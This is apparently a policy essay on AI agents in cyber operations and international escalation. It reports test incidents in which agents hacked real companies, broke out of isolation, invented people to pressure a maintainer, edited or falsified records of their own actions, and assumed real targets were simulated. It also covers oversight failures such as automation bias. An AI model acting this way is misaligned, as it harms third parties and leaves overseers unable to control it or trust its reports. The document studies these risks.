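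In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI could not determine whether the agent believed the situation was a fictional test.

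AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, about three days after the first of these actions, and stopped every run within an hour. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that officials briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later that day. This is the only one of these cases in which a state was running the agents.

Meta and Google have disclosed less about their cases, both of which occurred in tests by Irregular. It is unclear how their models interpreted their surroundings or who first noticed the intrusions. Meta said on 5 August that a configuration error had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) relays a press report that the model altered the victim's internal systems.

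Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly took no data. Google informed the companies and changed its testing procedures, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

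### Did the models fail, or the test environments?

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The company had told the models they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. McKerchar took a similar view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, calling the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drawing the same lessons from Anthropic's cases. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* stressed that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case came from the same fault in the test environment as Anthropic's. Even at AISI, faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to conclude that it could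 not solve the task within the rules.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly taken the evidence to be real at only 1 per cent of its steps.

The researchers also replayed the log from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real 88 per cent of the time, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, as often as before. The model dropped its original plan only when the researchers inserted a message stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet.

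Anthropic concluded that the models had two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

Opus 4.7 needed a different correction because it had already identified its target as real. In the replays, more evidence that the target was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model touched the system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

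Clear orders seem to help, but their effect can fade quickly. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three steps earlier. The logs of the three main incidents each contain roughly 1,300 to 2,100 actions. A military agent might also act long after someone wrote its orders.

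Both explanations are partly right. A closed connection would have prevented the Anthropic, Meta and Google intrusions. These cases are also weak evidence about test environments in general, since the same firm was involved in all of them. But models from three different developers attacked real companies when they could reach them, so the problem is unlikely to come from one developer's training.

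The environment explanation fits the OpenAI case least well, because the agents broke through the isolation themselves. But missing safeguards did contribute. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

Better containment only partly solves the problem for a government. A test agent does not need access to foreign networks, but an agent on an offensive mission does, and a defensive agent permitted to pursue intruders abroad may need it too. A government using such agents has to rely much more on the model to recognize what is outside its orders.

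### If the victim had been a foreign ministry

If a state were testing an agent during a crisis with another state, and the agent broke into the other state's foreign ministry or military networks, any wider conflict that resulted would be accidental. But the defenders would have to work that out from the traces the agent left.

The victims of an intrusion by an AI agent would probably see misused accounts, copied files and perhaps deleted records. They might learn more by investigating, as Hugging Face did. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and established that an autonomous system of agents was responsible, but it could not tell which model was behind them. In a crisis, that finding would not rule out a state-backed attack, because state-backed hackers use agents too.

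Some of the evidence in the AISI case would point towards a state. The agent used false identities, disguised the origin of its traffic and altered its earlier activity after being challenged. An experienced investigator would associate all of this with an intelligence service.

| What the victim wants to know | Evidence on its own network | Evidence that the agent's owner holds |
|---|---|---|
| Was the intruder an AI agent? | The speed and number of its actions | Records of the launch |
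| Whose agent was it? | Often nothing conclusive | Account and server records |
| What did it want? | The files and accounts it used | The task and the agent's written reasoning |
| Did anyone choose this target? | Almost nothing | The task, the permitted targets and staff messages |

The victim's network might contain a few clues that the intrusion was an exercise. On the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found user accounts whose names referred to a capture-the-flag contest, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. But a spy could also create such accounts to disguise an intrusion.

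The best evidence that no state had ordered the intrusion would be the agent's instructions, which would name a fictional company and a flag to find. The victim would not have them, and the agent's owner could produce them only after discovering that its agent was responsible. That discovery took OpenAI nine days, even though Hugging Face had announced the breach in the meantime, and it took Anthropic months.

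The rival would then have to believe the records. An owner could easily forge instructions, and even genuine logs can be misleading. Anthropic had full access to its own logs, yet it published one explanation in July and a different one in September. Its researchers found that Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of its answers, but in 27 per cent when they described the question as private.

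OpenAI's agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that they had succeeded in about 7 per cent of the logs examined, though only in places and on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring software, not investigators, but a suspicious government could use the finding to dismiss the logs. OpenAI answered such doubts by letting the three outside researchers work on its premises and read more than a thousand unredacted logs. A defence ministry would be much less likely to give a rival such access to a secret system.

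### When a model suspects a test

None of these intrusions led to a crisis between states. The models were running without some of their usual safeguards, and Anthropic found that its standard filters against hacking would have blocked its three main incidents.

The cases also don't show how often agents behave this way. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 comes from one exercise with open internet access. Anthropic's first review found six offending runs among 141,006, but that total includes every run in which a model might have reached the internet, whether or not a route was open. The victims Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed anything, so there may also be cases that nobody has found.

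To try to measure the risk, Anthropic rebuilt the situation in a simulation and gave its models a task they could solve only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In a separate test, the rate of attempts to break out of a closed environment fell from 59 per cent for Mythos 5 to zero for Mythos 5.1.

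The newer models behaved better, but the reasoning of all three models often included the correct suspicion that they were in a test. In every harmful run in the rebuilt situation, the model's reasoning had described at least part of the situation as fake. Such suspicions therefore appeared in at least four out of five runs with Mythos 5 and at least three out of ten with the newer models.

This makes the results hard to use as forecasts. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects it is being tested, the test will understate the danger. If it does harm because it takes the people involved to be simulated, the test may overstate the danger, provided that the model recognises real people when it encounters them. But Mythos 5 had strong evidence that it was on the real internet and still reasoned as though it were in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume a simulation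 when unsure because so much of their training takes place in simulated settings.

The problem would be worse in an international crisis. Real crises are rare but governments rehearse them often, so an agent built for one would probably have been through many exercises before its first real case. It might then mistake a sudden alert about a hostile power for another exercise. A defence ministry cannot stage a real crisis to test whether its agent would notice the difference.

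## Have cyber operations led to escalation before?

States have answered cyberattacks with sanctions, diplomatic protests and cyber operations of their own, but rarely with anything more dangerous. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis worried more than most scholars about escalation, but in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) they accepted that no state had responded to another state's cyberattack with armed force. Jacquelyn Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) reviews later research and finds that wargames, surveys and collections of cases all suggest that cyber operations do not make crises more violent and sometimes calm them.

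This record is a good reason to doubt that AI agents will start wars by hacking. Its strength as evidence depends on why states held back from escalating, because some of the causes may disappear when AI agents carry out the operations.

### The record from 2000 to 2020

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset from public reports of operations between rival states. They count a whole campaign as one entry, even if the hackers broke into thousands of machines.

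In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Valeriano and Jensen analysed 272 cyber operations from 2000 to 2016. For each one, they looked for the victim's most severe cyber retaliation within a year. Victims retaliated in this way after only 89 operations, about a third, and 54 of these responses were minor, such as defacing a website or flooding it with traffic. The United States carried out 25 of the other 35. American operators typically waited inside Russian or Chinese hackers' networks, gathered intelligence and then struck at a specific threat. No response scored above 6 on a ten-point severity scale, where 7 or more means lasting national damage or deaths.

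The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* (2022) describes a later version of the dataset, which runs to 2020 and contains 433 incidents. Of these, 61 per cent were espionage, 28 per cent were simple disruption, and about 11 per cent were attempts to damage or destroy a system. Again, no incident scored above 6. Even a destructive attack may bring only a diplomatic response. When Iran attacked Albanian networks in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's collective-defence clause but expelled Iranian diplomats instead.

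The dataset includes only operations that someone had publicly attributed to a state, and its figure of one third leaves out sanctions, indictments and other replies outside cyberspace. It also misses secret replies, which is a bigger gap. Healey and Jervis point out that President Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom in 2018 to attack Iranian infrastructure, so a later Iranian attack might have been a reprisal without researchers knowing it. The dataset's severity scores measure the harm done, which may not match what the victim regarded as escalation.

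Healey and Jervis also argue that escalation should be looked for in the long-term trend rather than in single exchanges. The US military's central cyber force grew from nothing in 1988 to about 25 people in 1998, 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and many other states built forces of their own. Some of that growth surely reflects a more connected world, though they doubt that this explains much of it. Iran is their stronger example. Its hackers had concentrated on dissidents until the United States and Israel sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment with the Stuxnet program, after which Iran raced to build and use cyber forces against other states. A search for replies within a year could easily miss a response that took longer to prepare.

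### A firebreak between hacking and force

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used a survey experiment to test whether Americans judge an attack only by its effects. They kept the damage the same, such as a destroyed power plant, and varied whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Healey and Jervis report that respondents thought a cyberattack less severe than a physical attack with the same result, and were much less willing to answer it with force. Kreps and Schneider concluded that a firebreak separates cyberattacks from armed force. It is unclear why people make this distinction. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of public support for retaliation, notes that people react to cyber and conventional terrorism in psychologically similar ways.

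The reluctance to escalate in response to cyberattacks has limits. *Ladder Theory Part II* (The World, 2022) describes a survey by Leal and Musgrave in which people chose harsher retaliation as the harm from a cyberattack grew. They chose the most drastic retaliation when the attack caused deaths, and similar retaliation when it caused billions of dollars in economic damage.

People also seem reluctant to launch cyberattacks themselves. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports an experiment in which 800 people recruited online responded to an imaginary crisis. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred offensive cyber operations.

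Members of the public do not order retaliation, and these respondents had nothing at stake. The surveys matter mainly because leaders consider how voters will react. A rival's leaders can read them too, and Healey and Jervis conclude that if Americans would not take a surprise cyberattack very seriously even when it caused death and destruction, a rival has a reason to try one. The firebreak may therefore encourage attacks as well as discourage retaliation.

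### Why leaders have room to hold back

Erica and Shawn Lonergan attribute the restraint to the practical difficulties of hacking. As Healey and Jervis summarise it, the Lonergans' 2019 article gives four reasons for calling cyber operations "imperfect tools of escalation". First, a state that wants to hit back in a sudden crisis may have no cyber operation ready. Second, the effects are uncertain and often limited, so a leader cannot count on them to hurt or impress a rival. Third, an attack reveals the weakness it exploits, which the victim can then repair. Fourth, the victim has few suitable ways to reply with armed force, since most people would think it absurd to bomb a city over disabled government computers.

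In their book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), the Lonergans add that secrecy gives leaders time to calm down. If the attacker can plausibly deny an attack, or the public never hears of it, the victim can delay or skip a reply without looking weak. Leaders may also prefer to keep spying on a network rather than disrupt it and lose their access. The Lonergans make an exception for operations that threaten nuclear systems.

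A crisis in June 2019 fits their account. After Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people. He allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computers instead, and Iran did not respond violently. Valeriano and Jensen see a similar substitution in Russia's dispute with Turkey. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of junk traffic hit Turkish banks and government websites, which was much less dangerous than a missile strike.

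The war in Ukraine is further evidence that cyberattacks have limited effects. In *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy*, a 2022 article for Foreign Affairs, Erica Lonergan described their role in the war as negligible. Hackers from the Russian Sandworm group had apparently broken into a company that supplied power to two million Ukrainians, but defenders stopped them before they did any damage. However, because the war had already begun, it is weak evidence about whether a cyberattack could start one.

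### Ordinary times and crises

Healey and Jervis agree with most of this for ordinary times, when hacking acts as what they call a pressure release. But nearly all the evidence comes from the decades after 1991, when the major powers were at peace with one another. Conditions are different in a serious crisis, which the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* defines by high stakes, time pressure and an increased chance of war.

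In such conditions, Healey and Jervis expect cyber operations to make matters worse. Leaders who think war is likely may approve attacks they would have considered reckless a month earlier. They also have a reason to hurry, because many cyber weapons depend on surprise and stop working once the other side repairs the weakness they exploit. Healey and Jervis compare this pressure to the mobilisation timetables that preceded the First World War. They call the overall effect the "escalation inversion", because the qualities that make hacking seem safe in peacetime, such as doing temporary damage without killing anyone, tempt leaders to use it early in a crisis.

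In Gambrill and Schroeder's *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (2022), a discussion among experts, Michael Fischerkeller, who advocates constant American cyber operations against rivals' hackers, accepted that the record shows little escalation in day-to-day competition. But he saw no empirical evidence that this would hold in a militarised crisis. Erica Lonergan replied in general terms that wargames, statistics, surveys and case studies gave little support to the fear of escalation.

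Neither side of the debate has much evidence about serious crises. The pessimists can't point to a crisis that a cyberattack turned into a war, and the events of June 2019 seem to count against their view. Healey and Jervis allow for such cases by saying that hacking can still relieve pressure when both parties to a conflict strongly want to limit it. That is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to test, because outsiders usually infer how much the parties wanted to limit a conflict from how it ended.

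### A wargame with 580 players

Wargames can at least show how people plan when a crisis looks real to them. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020. The players included military officers, officials, academics and students, and about 71 per cent were American. Roughly one in six had nuclear expertise, and a similar share had cyber expertise.

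Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the milder of two scenarios, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region, moves in and threatens to use any means, including nuclear weapons, to keep it. In the severe scenario, which 97 teams played, the neighbour invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

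The researchers randomly gave each team an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. A team with an exploit could break into the neighbour's nuclear command and control and cut off its ability to launch. A team with a vulnerability learned that the neighbour could do the same to it. In almost the same words, the researchers told teams with either one that the attack would probably work, but that nobody knew for how long. They deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be. If even this exploit had made no difference, they could have concluded that weaker ones wouldn't either.

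| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert (milder scenario) | Used the exploit (severe scenario) | Used nuclear weapons (severe scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

Teams' fear of their own vulnerability did not lead them to use nuclear weapons early. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario, and no plan in either scenario linked a nuclear attack to that fear. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the milder scenario and 48 per cent in the severe one said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

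Overconfidence was more dangerous. Only eight or nine teams used nuclear weapons, but all of them had an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, the probability of this would have been well under 1 per cent. Players trusted the exploit even though its description was as hedged as the vulnerability's. In the severe scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

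The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the severe scenario, 43 teams wrote that they would try to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the exploit, 19 combined it with attacks outside cyberspace, such as air strikes, and four planned such attacks without it. Many players chose the exploit because they considered it covert and less escalatory than the alternatives. A real government that thought the same could easily cause inadvertent escalation, because a rival that suddenly lost control of its nuclear weapons might expect a first strike.

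Vulnerability created a different danger, because some teams gave lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems the authority to launch so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on command and control. This finding is less firm than the figures for attacks and alerts, because the form teams used to choose their actions did not list predelegation or automation, and the evidence comes from what teams wrote in their own words.

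Each team made one plan per scenario and faced no live opponent. The game therefore shows what people might try, but not how a rival would respond or whether the players would have backed down.

### Which restraints survive when agents do the work?

The sceptics' evidence comes almost entirely from operations that people planned, approved and responded to. Some of the restraints they describe depend on that human involvement, while others depend on the targets or on public attitudes.

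| Restraint | What it depends on | Likely effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| An attack takes too long to prepare in a crisis. | Slow, skilled work | Weaken it |
| An attack uses up valuable access. | Small numbers of usable break-ins | Weaken it |
| Secrecy lets both sides avoid a public quarrel. | Few and careful operators | Uncertain |
| A cyberattack does limited damage. | Mainly the target | Little change for one attack, but more damage from many |
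| The public sees hacking as less serious than bombing. | Human attitudes and few deaths | Little change |
| The victim gives a mild reply or none. | A person deciding on the reply | Remove it if the reply is automatic |
| The attacker doubts that an attack will work. | Strong defences and realistic leaders | Could go either way |

The clearest change AI agents bring to cyber operations is speed. Judging by the Artex espionage campaign, a government with similar tools might have more options ready when a crisis began. But to disable an air-defence radar, an agent would need to understand specialised equipment that it may never have been able to practise on.

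Faster break-ins would also give a government less reason to avoid an attack that exposes its way into a network, because it could expect to get back in within days. The agent may not consider the loss of access at all. An experienced operator who is about to disable a server might ask whether their own country's spies are using it, but an agent would need orders to check and a way to find out.

Secrecy is harder to judge, because more intrusions mean more chances of discovery, but some victims of the 2026 test incidents had noticed nothing. Agents also give both sides a new way to save face, since the attacker can blame a malfunction, and a victim that wants to avoid a fight can accept the excuse.

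The historical record would also be less reassuring if cyber operations became much more frequent, because a few hundred cases cannot establish that several thousand would be safe. If none of the 433 incidents in the dataset led to an armed reply, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 144, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the past pace of roughly 21 incidents a year would produce one armed reply every seven years, and ten times that pace would produce more than one a year. The true rate could be far lower, especially if most of the additional operations were espionage. The calculation also treats incidents as independent, which they often are not.

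Agents could also disrupt hundreds of companies at once. Even if no single intrusion did enough harm to provoke a government, the combined losses could reach the billions of dollars that led Leal and Musgrave's respondents to favour harsh retaliation. Short of such losses, the public might tolerate hacking by agents as much as hacking by people, because its tolerance seems to depend on the means of attack and the harm done rather than on who carries out the attack.

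That tolerance would not restrain an automatic reply. About two thirds of the operations that Valeriano and Jensen studied drew no cyber response within a year, and officials who knew of an attack could decide not to respond. A defensive agent with standing orders to strike back would remove that choice. A defensive agent could instead make restraint more dependable if its orders and access confined it to its own network, because anger and pressure from voters would not affect its response.

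Agents could also strengthen restraint by improving defences. Schneider and colleagues recommend making nuclear networks more resilient because attackers who doubt an exploit will work are less likely to use it. But players in their wargame trusted the exploit despite warnings about its uncertainty, and agents could encourage the same mistake by overstating their success, as Claude sometimes did in the 2025 espionage campaign. Those hackers had time to check Claude's results, but a minister in a crisis might have to decide whether to attack before anyone had tested the agent's claim.

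The wargame also suggests that governments may delegate more authority as they become more afraid. Teams predelegated nuclear launches because they feared losing control of their weapons. A government that fears losing its networks within minutes would have a similar reason to let a defensive agent strike back without human approval, even if it had required that approval in peacetime.

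## Does machine speed leave people too little time to decide?

Machine speed can leave people too little time to decide if governments let their agents retaliate without approval. A ministry whose network is under attack has to block the intruder quickly, but it rarely has to retaliate quickly. An agent with permission to do both can retaliate, come under attack from the other side's agent and retaliate again before any official understands what happened.

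### The four steps of a response

A state that responds to a cyberattack has to detect the attack, work out who is responsible, authorise a reply and carry it out. AI agents shorten some of these steps much more than others.

AI agents can make detection much faster. If an agent looks in the right place, it may detect in seconds a pattern that an analyst would find the next day.

Attributing an attack is still slow. An agent can quickly trace hostile traffic to a machine, but finding out who gave the orders, and why, depends largely on records the attacker holds. OpenAI had such records and still needed nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face breach.

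Authorisation is slow for a different reason. An agent can list a minister's options in seconds, but ministers may need time to argue about whether the government is willing to risk a confrontation over a damaged network. Governments can remove this delay only by predelegating the authority to respond.

The speed of the last step depends on where the action takes place. Blocking traffic at home takes moments. An attack abroad can be just as quick if hackers already have access to the target, but otherwise they have to break in first.

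In an invented example, detecting an attack takes one day, attributing it takes seven, authorising a response takes two and carrying it out takes one. If AI agents cut detection and action to a few minutes, the total falls only from eleven days to about nine. A government can respond in minutes only by skipping attribution and political judgment, as it does under a standing order to strike back.

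### Fifteen rounds before anyone looks

Suppose that, under such orders, the automated defences of two rival states are both allowed to retaliate. If the systems take turns, with one reply every two minutes, they will exchange 15 replies in the 30 minutes officials need to review the situation. These numbers are again illustrative.

How intense an exchange the officials find depends on how strong each reply is compared with the one before. If each reply is *r* times as strong as the last, the intensity after *n* replies is *rⁿ* times what it was at the start. After half an hour, the exchange is about 15 times as intense if *r* is 1.2, but has faded to about a fifth of its starting intensity if *r* is 0.9.

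| Time until review | Replies by then | Intensity if each reply is 0.9 times the last | Intensity if each reply is 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 0.2 | 15 |
| 60 minutes | 30 | 0.04 | 237 |

Speed is therefore dangerous when replies amplify. When they weaken, faster machines end the quarrel sooner.

The simplest thing that could push the ratio above one is an order to hit back slightly harder each time to deter the other side. The ratio can also exceed one without anyone intending it, because each defender can measure the damage to its own network but has to guess at the damage it has done abroad. If both agents try to match the last attack exactly but overestimate the harm they have suffered by a fifth, the ratio is 1.2.

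Another cause is the agent's goal. An agent ordered to stop an attack may try stronger or broader measures when its first response fails, and the attack will continue as long as the other side's agent has the same orders. A rise in the alert level could also loosen the limits on both agents mid-exchange.

One cautious government can be enough to reverse the escalation. If one side's replies are 1.2 times as strong as the attacks it receives and the other side's are 0.8 times as strong, the intensity falls by 4 per cent with every pair of replies. If one side's agent cannot act outside its own network, the exchange ends after the first round because that agent cannot strike back.

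The example leaves out the fact that real attackers run out of targets and usable ways to break in, so the growth could not continue for long. Even an exchange that fades could be dangerous, because the first reply might cross a threshold by disabling something the rival considers vital.

### From flash crash to "flash war"

The fear of runaway exchanges between machines comes in large part from the stock market. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of their losses in less than an hour. A large automated sale had set off other trading programs, which reacted to one another faster than people could follow.

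Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that armed forces could suffer the same kind of accident, a "flash war". He pointed out that regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast, but no such mechanism exists on a battlefield.

Scharre explained in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours why armed forces might still hand decisions to machines. He recalled that Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, had asked how the United States should respond if its rivals delegate to machines that decide faster but badly. A military that distrusts such machines may adopt them to keep up. Scharre expects it will be several decades before large-scale fighting outpaces human control, but he was thinking mainly of drones and missiles, and agents already work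 at that pace in cyber operations.

A chain reaction is harder to start among military agents than in the stock market. Trading programs all respond to the same public prices and can buy or sell at any moment, while a military agent has to find a way into each new target and may not be able to tell whether its last attack worked. Once started, a military chain reaction would probably be harder to stop, because rival states have no equivalent of a stock exchange, which can suspend trading or cancel the day's trades.

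People can also learn from failures in a stock market. Regulators could study the records of the 2010 crash and of the smaller ones that followed. Armed forces can't fight thousands of small wars to find out how their AI agents react to an enemy's. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a system may work well in tests and still behave unexpectedly when it meets an opponent's system.

Prices also move as soon as trading programs trade. But two AI agents might wreck each other's networks in half an hour and still start a war only if leaders or other armed systems responded with force. People would still have some time to stop at that point, and there is evidence from the Cold War of what they can do in a few minutes.

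### What people did with a few minutes

In November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and judged the alarm false within minutes.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, faced a similar alarm in September 1983. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. As Scharre tells it, Petrov doubted the alarm because the system was new, and he knew that new technology often failed. An American first strike with only five missiles also made little sense, and the ground radar operators he called saw nothing. Petrov thought the odds were about even, but he correctly reported a malfunction.

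Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and his superiors might have rejected the alarm anyway. Still, in both cases people used a little time to compare the alarm with a separate source of information and ask whether an attack made sense. Time alone would not have been enough. A supervisor who sees only an agent's own summary has nothing to compare it with, however long the review lasts.

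According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), American commanders held more than 20,000 first-stage conferences to assess possible missile attacks between 1977 and the mid-1980s. Of these, 1,152 went on to a second stage, nearly three a week. If an automated system with an error rate of one in a thousand had responded to each of those 1,152 cases, it would probably have made at least one mistake.

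Scharre argues that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. His interviewer objected that modern language models can take the stakes into account and reason about why an enemy might launch only five missiles. That is a fair objection to treating them like older automation, but the hacking tests of 2026 are a reason for caution. In those tests, Claude Mythos 5 considered whether its surroundings were real and reasoned its way to the wrong answer.

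### Do supervisors catch the mistakes?

People can have time to decide and still add little judgement of their own. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Johnson (2022) imagines a "flash war" over Taiwan in which people authorise every attack. A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese unmanned vessel at 06:30. At 07:20, an American AI system recommends a show of force, and the White House approves a bomber flight five minutes later. A Chinese system advises a limited first strike at 07:45, and Chinese leaders also approve within five minutes. By 07:55, the American system is recommending a nuclear strike. The scenario is fictional and isn't evidence of how leaders would behave, but it illustrates how a crisis could escalate quickly even when people must approve every attack.

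Psychologists call this danger automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats this over-reliance as a greater risk in military AI than the technology itself.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) cites experimental work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who asked people to monitor a system with or without a computer's advice. The advice was very reliable but not perfect, and people who received it did worse than those who worked alone. They missed events that the computer failed to point out, and they followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments.

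The same thing happened in war in 2003, when American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft. Horowitz attributes this to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined air-defence incidents in the US Army and Navy alongside accidents with cars and airliners. They warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

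More knowledge of AI seems to help, though perhaps not at first. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries completed an identification task related to national security. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more showed automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to trained officers, but it suggests that a short introductory course could increase supervisors' confidence more than it improves their judgment.

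The closest evidence about agents comes from software developers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more direct test, described in a blog post by Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An agent working at the speed of the Artex hackers would issue 50 commands in two minutes.

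An automatic filter in the same test blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for fewer human approvals, but the gap is large. Filters may well be better than tired people at catching commands that engineers already know to be dangerous. Filters are much harder to write for commands that are technically ordinary but would alarm a foreign government.

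Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but users probably also read them more carefully. If officers behave the same way, they will do more good by questioning an agent's mission before it starts than by approving hundreds of steps during a crisis.

### How much does time pressure add to the risk?

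Kempkey and colleagues offer a way to think about this. They are interested in how small wars turn into wars between great powers, and they express the risk as a product:

*Risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposing sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of de-escalation)*

The last two factors matter most here. The chance of escalation measures the pressure towards a direct clash, and the final factor is the chance that leaders fail to contain that pressure. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the pressure was very high, but leaders defused it. The more reliably leaders do this, the less escalation adds to the risk, and if they always succeeded, the risk would be zero.

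Time pressure can affect both the chance that a crisis escalates and the chance that leaders then contain it. Kempkey and colleagues list it mainly under escalation, because fast automated systems leave less room for human judgment. But they also say that having hours to decide helped leaders contain crises during the Cold War, which is a point about de-escalation. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of escalation is 20 per cent and that leaders contain 90 per cent of such cases. The chance of an uncontained escalation is then 2 per cent. If faster machines raise the chance of escalation to 30 per cent, the chance of an uncontained one rises to 3 per cent. If leaders also have less time to talk and contain only 80 per cent of cases, it rises to 6 per cent.

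The researchers do not put their own figures into the formula. They judge it "somewhat likely" that AI will raise the risk of great-power war through smaller conflicts that draw in the great powers, but they accept that the increase may be small.

Their reading of the Cold War is also open to question. Dozens of conflicts drew in the superpowers on opposing sides, and none led to a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the pressure was high and that leaders contained it, but low pressure would have produced the same record. In support, they cite the false alarms and Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed to defending an ally. In 41.4 per cent of those cases, the commitment failed to stop the opponent from escalating. This is good evidence that crises were dangerous, but little evidence of how much the leaders' extra hours contributed to the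 outcome.

### The case for worrying less about speed

Faster machines can also give people more time. If missiles will land in half an hour, a warning system that identifies them five minutes sooner gives leaders five more minutes to decide. Horowitz argues that better detection could reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false alarm, and Scharre and Johnson accept that AI might help in this way. By the same logic, an agent that quickly isolates an infected computer gives investigators time to find out who attacked it. The benefit disappears if leaders use the earlier warning to strike earlier, or if the rival's weapons become faster too.

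Horowitz also doubts that leaders will want to respond at machine speed. They usually avoid limiting their own choices, especially over nuclear weapons, and armed forces like to control their most destructive systems. He expects the most caution from states that are confident their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, since they don't need to respond at once. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

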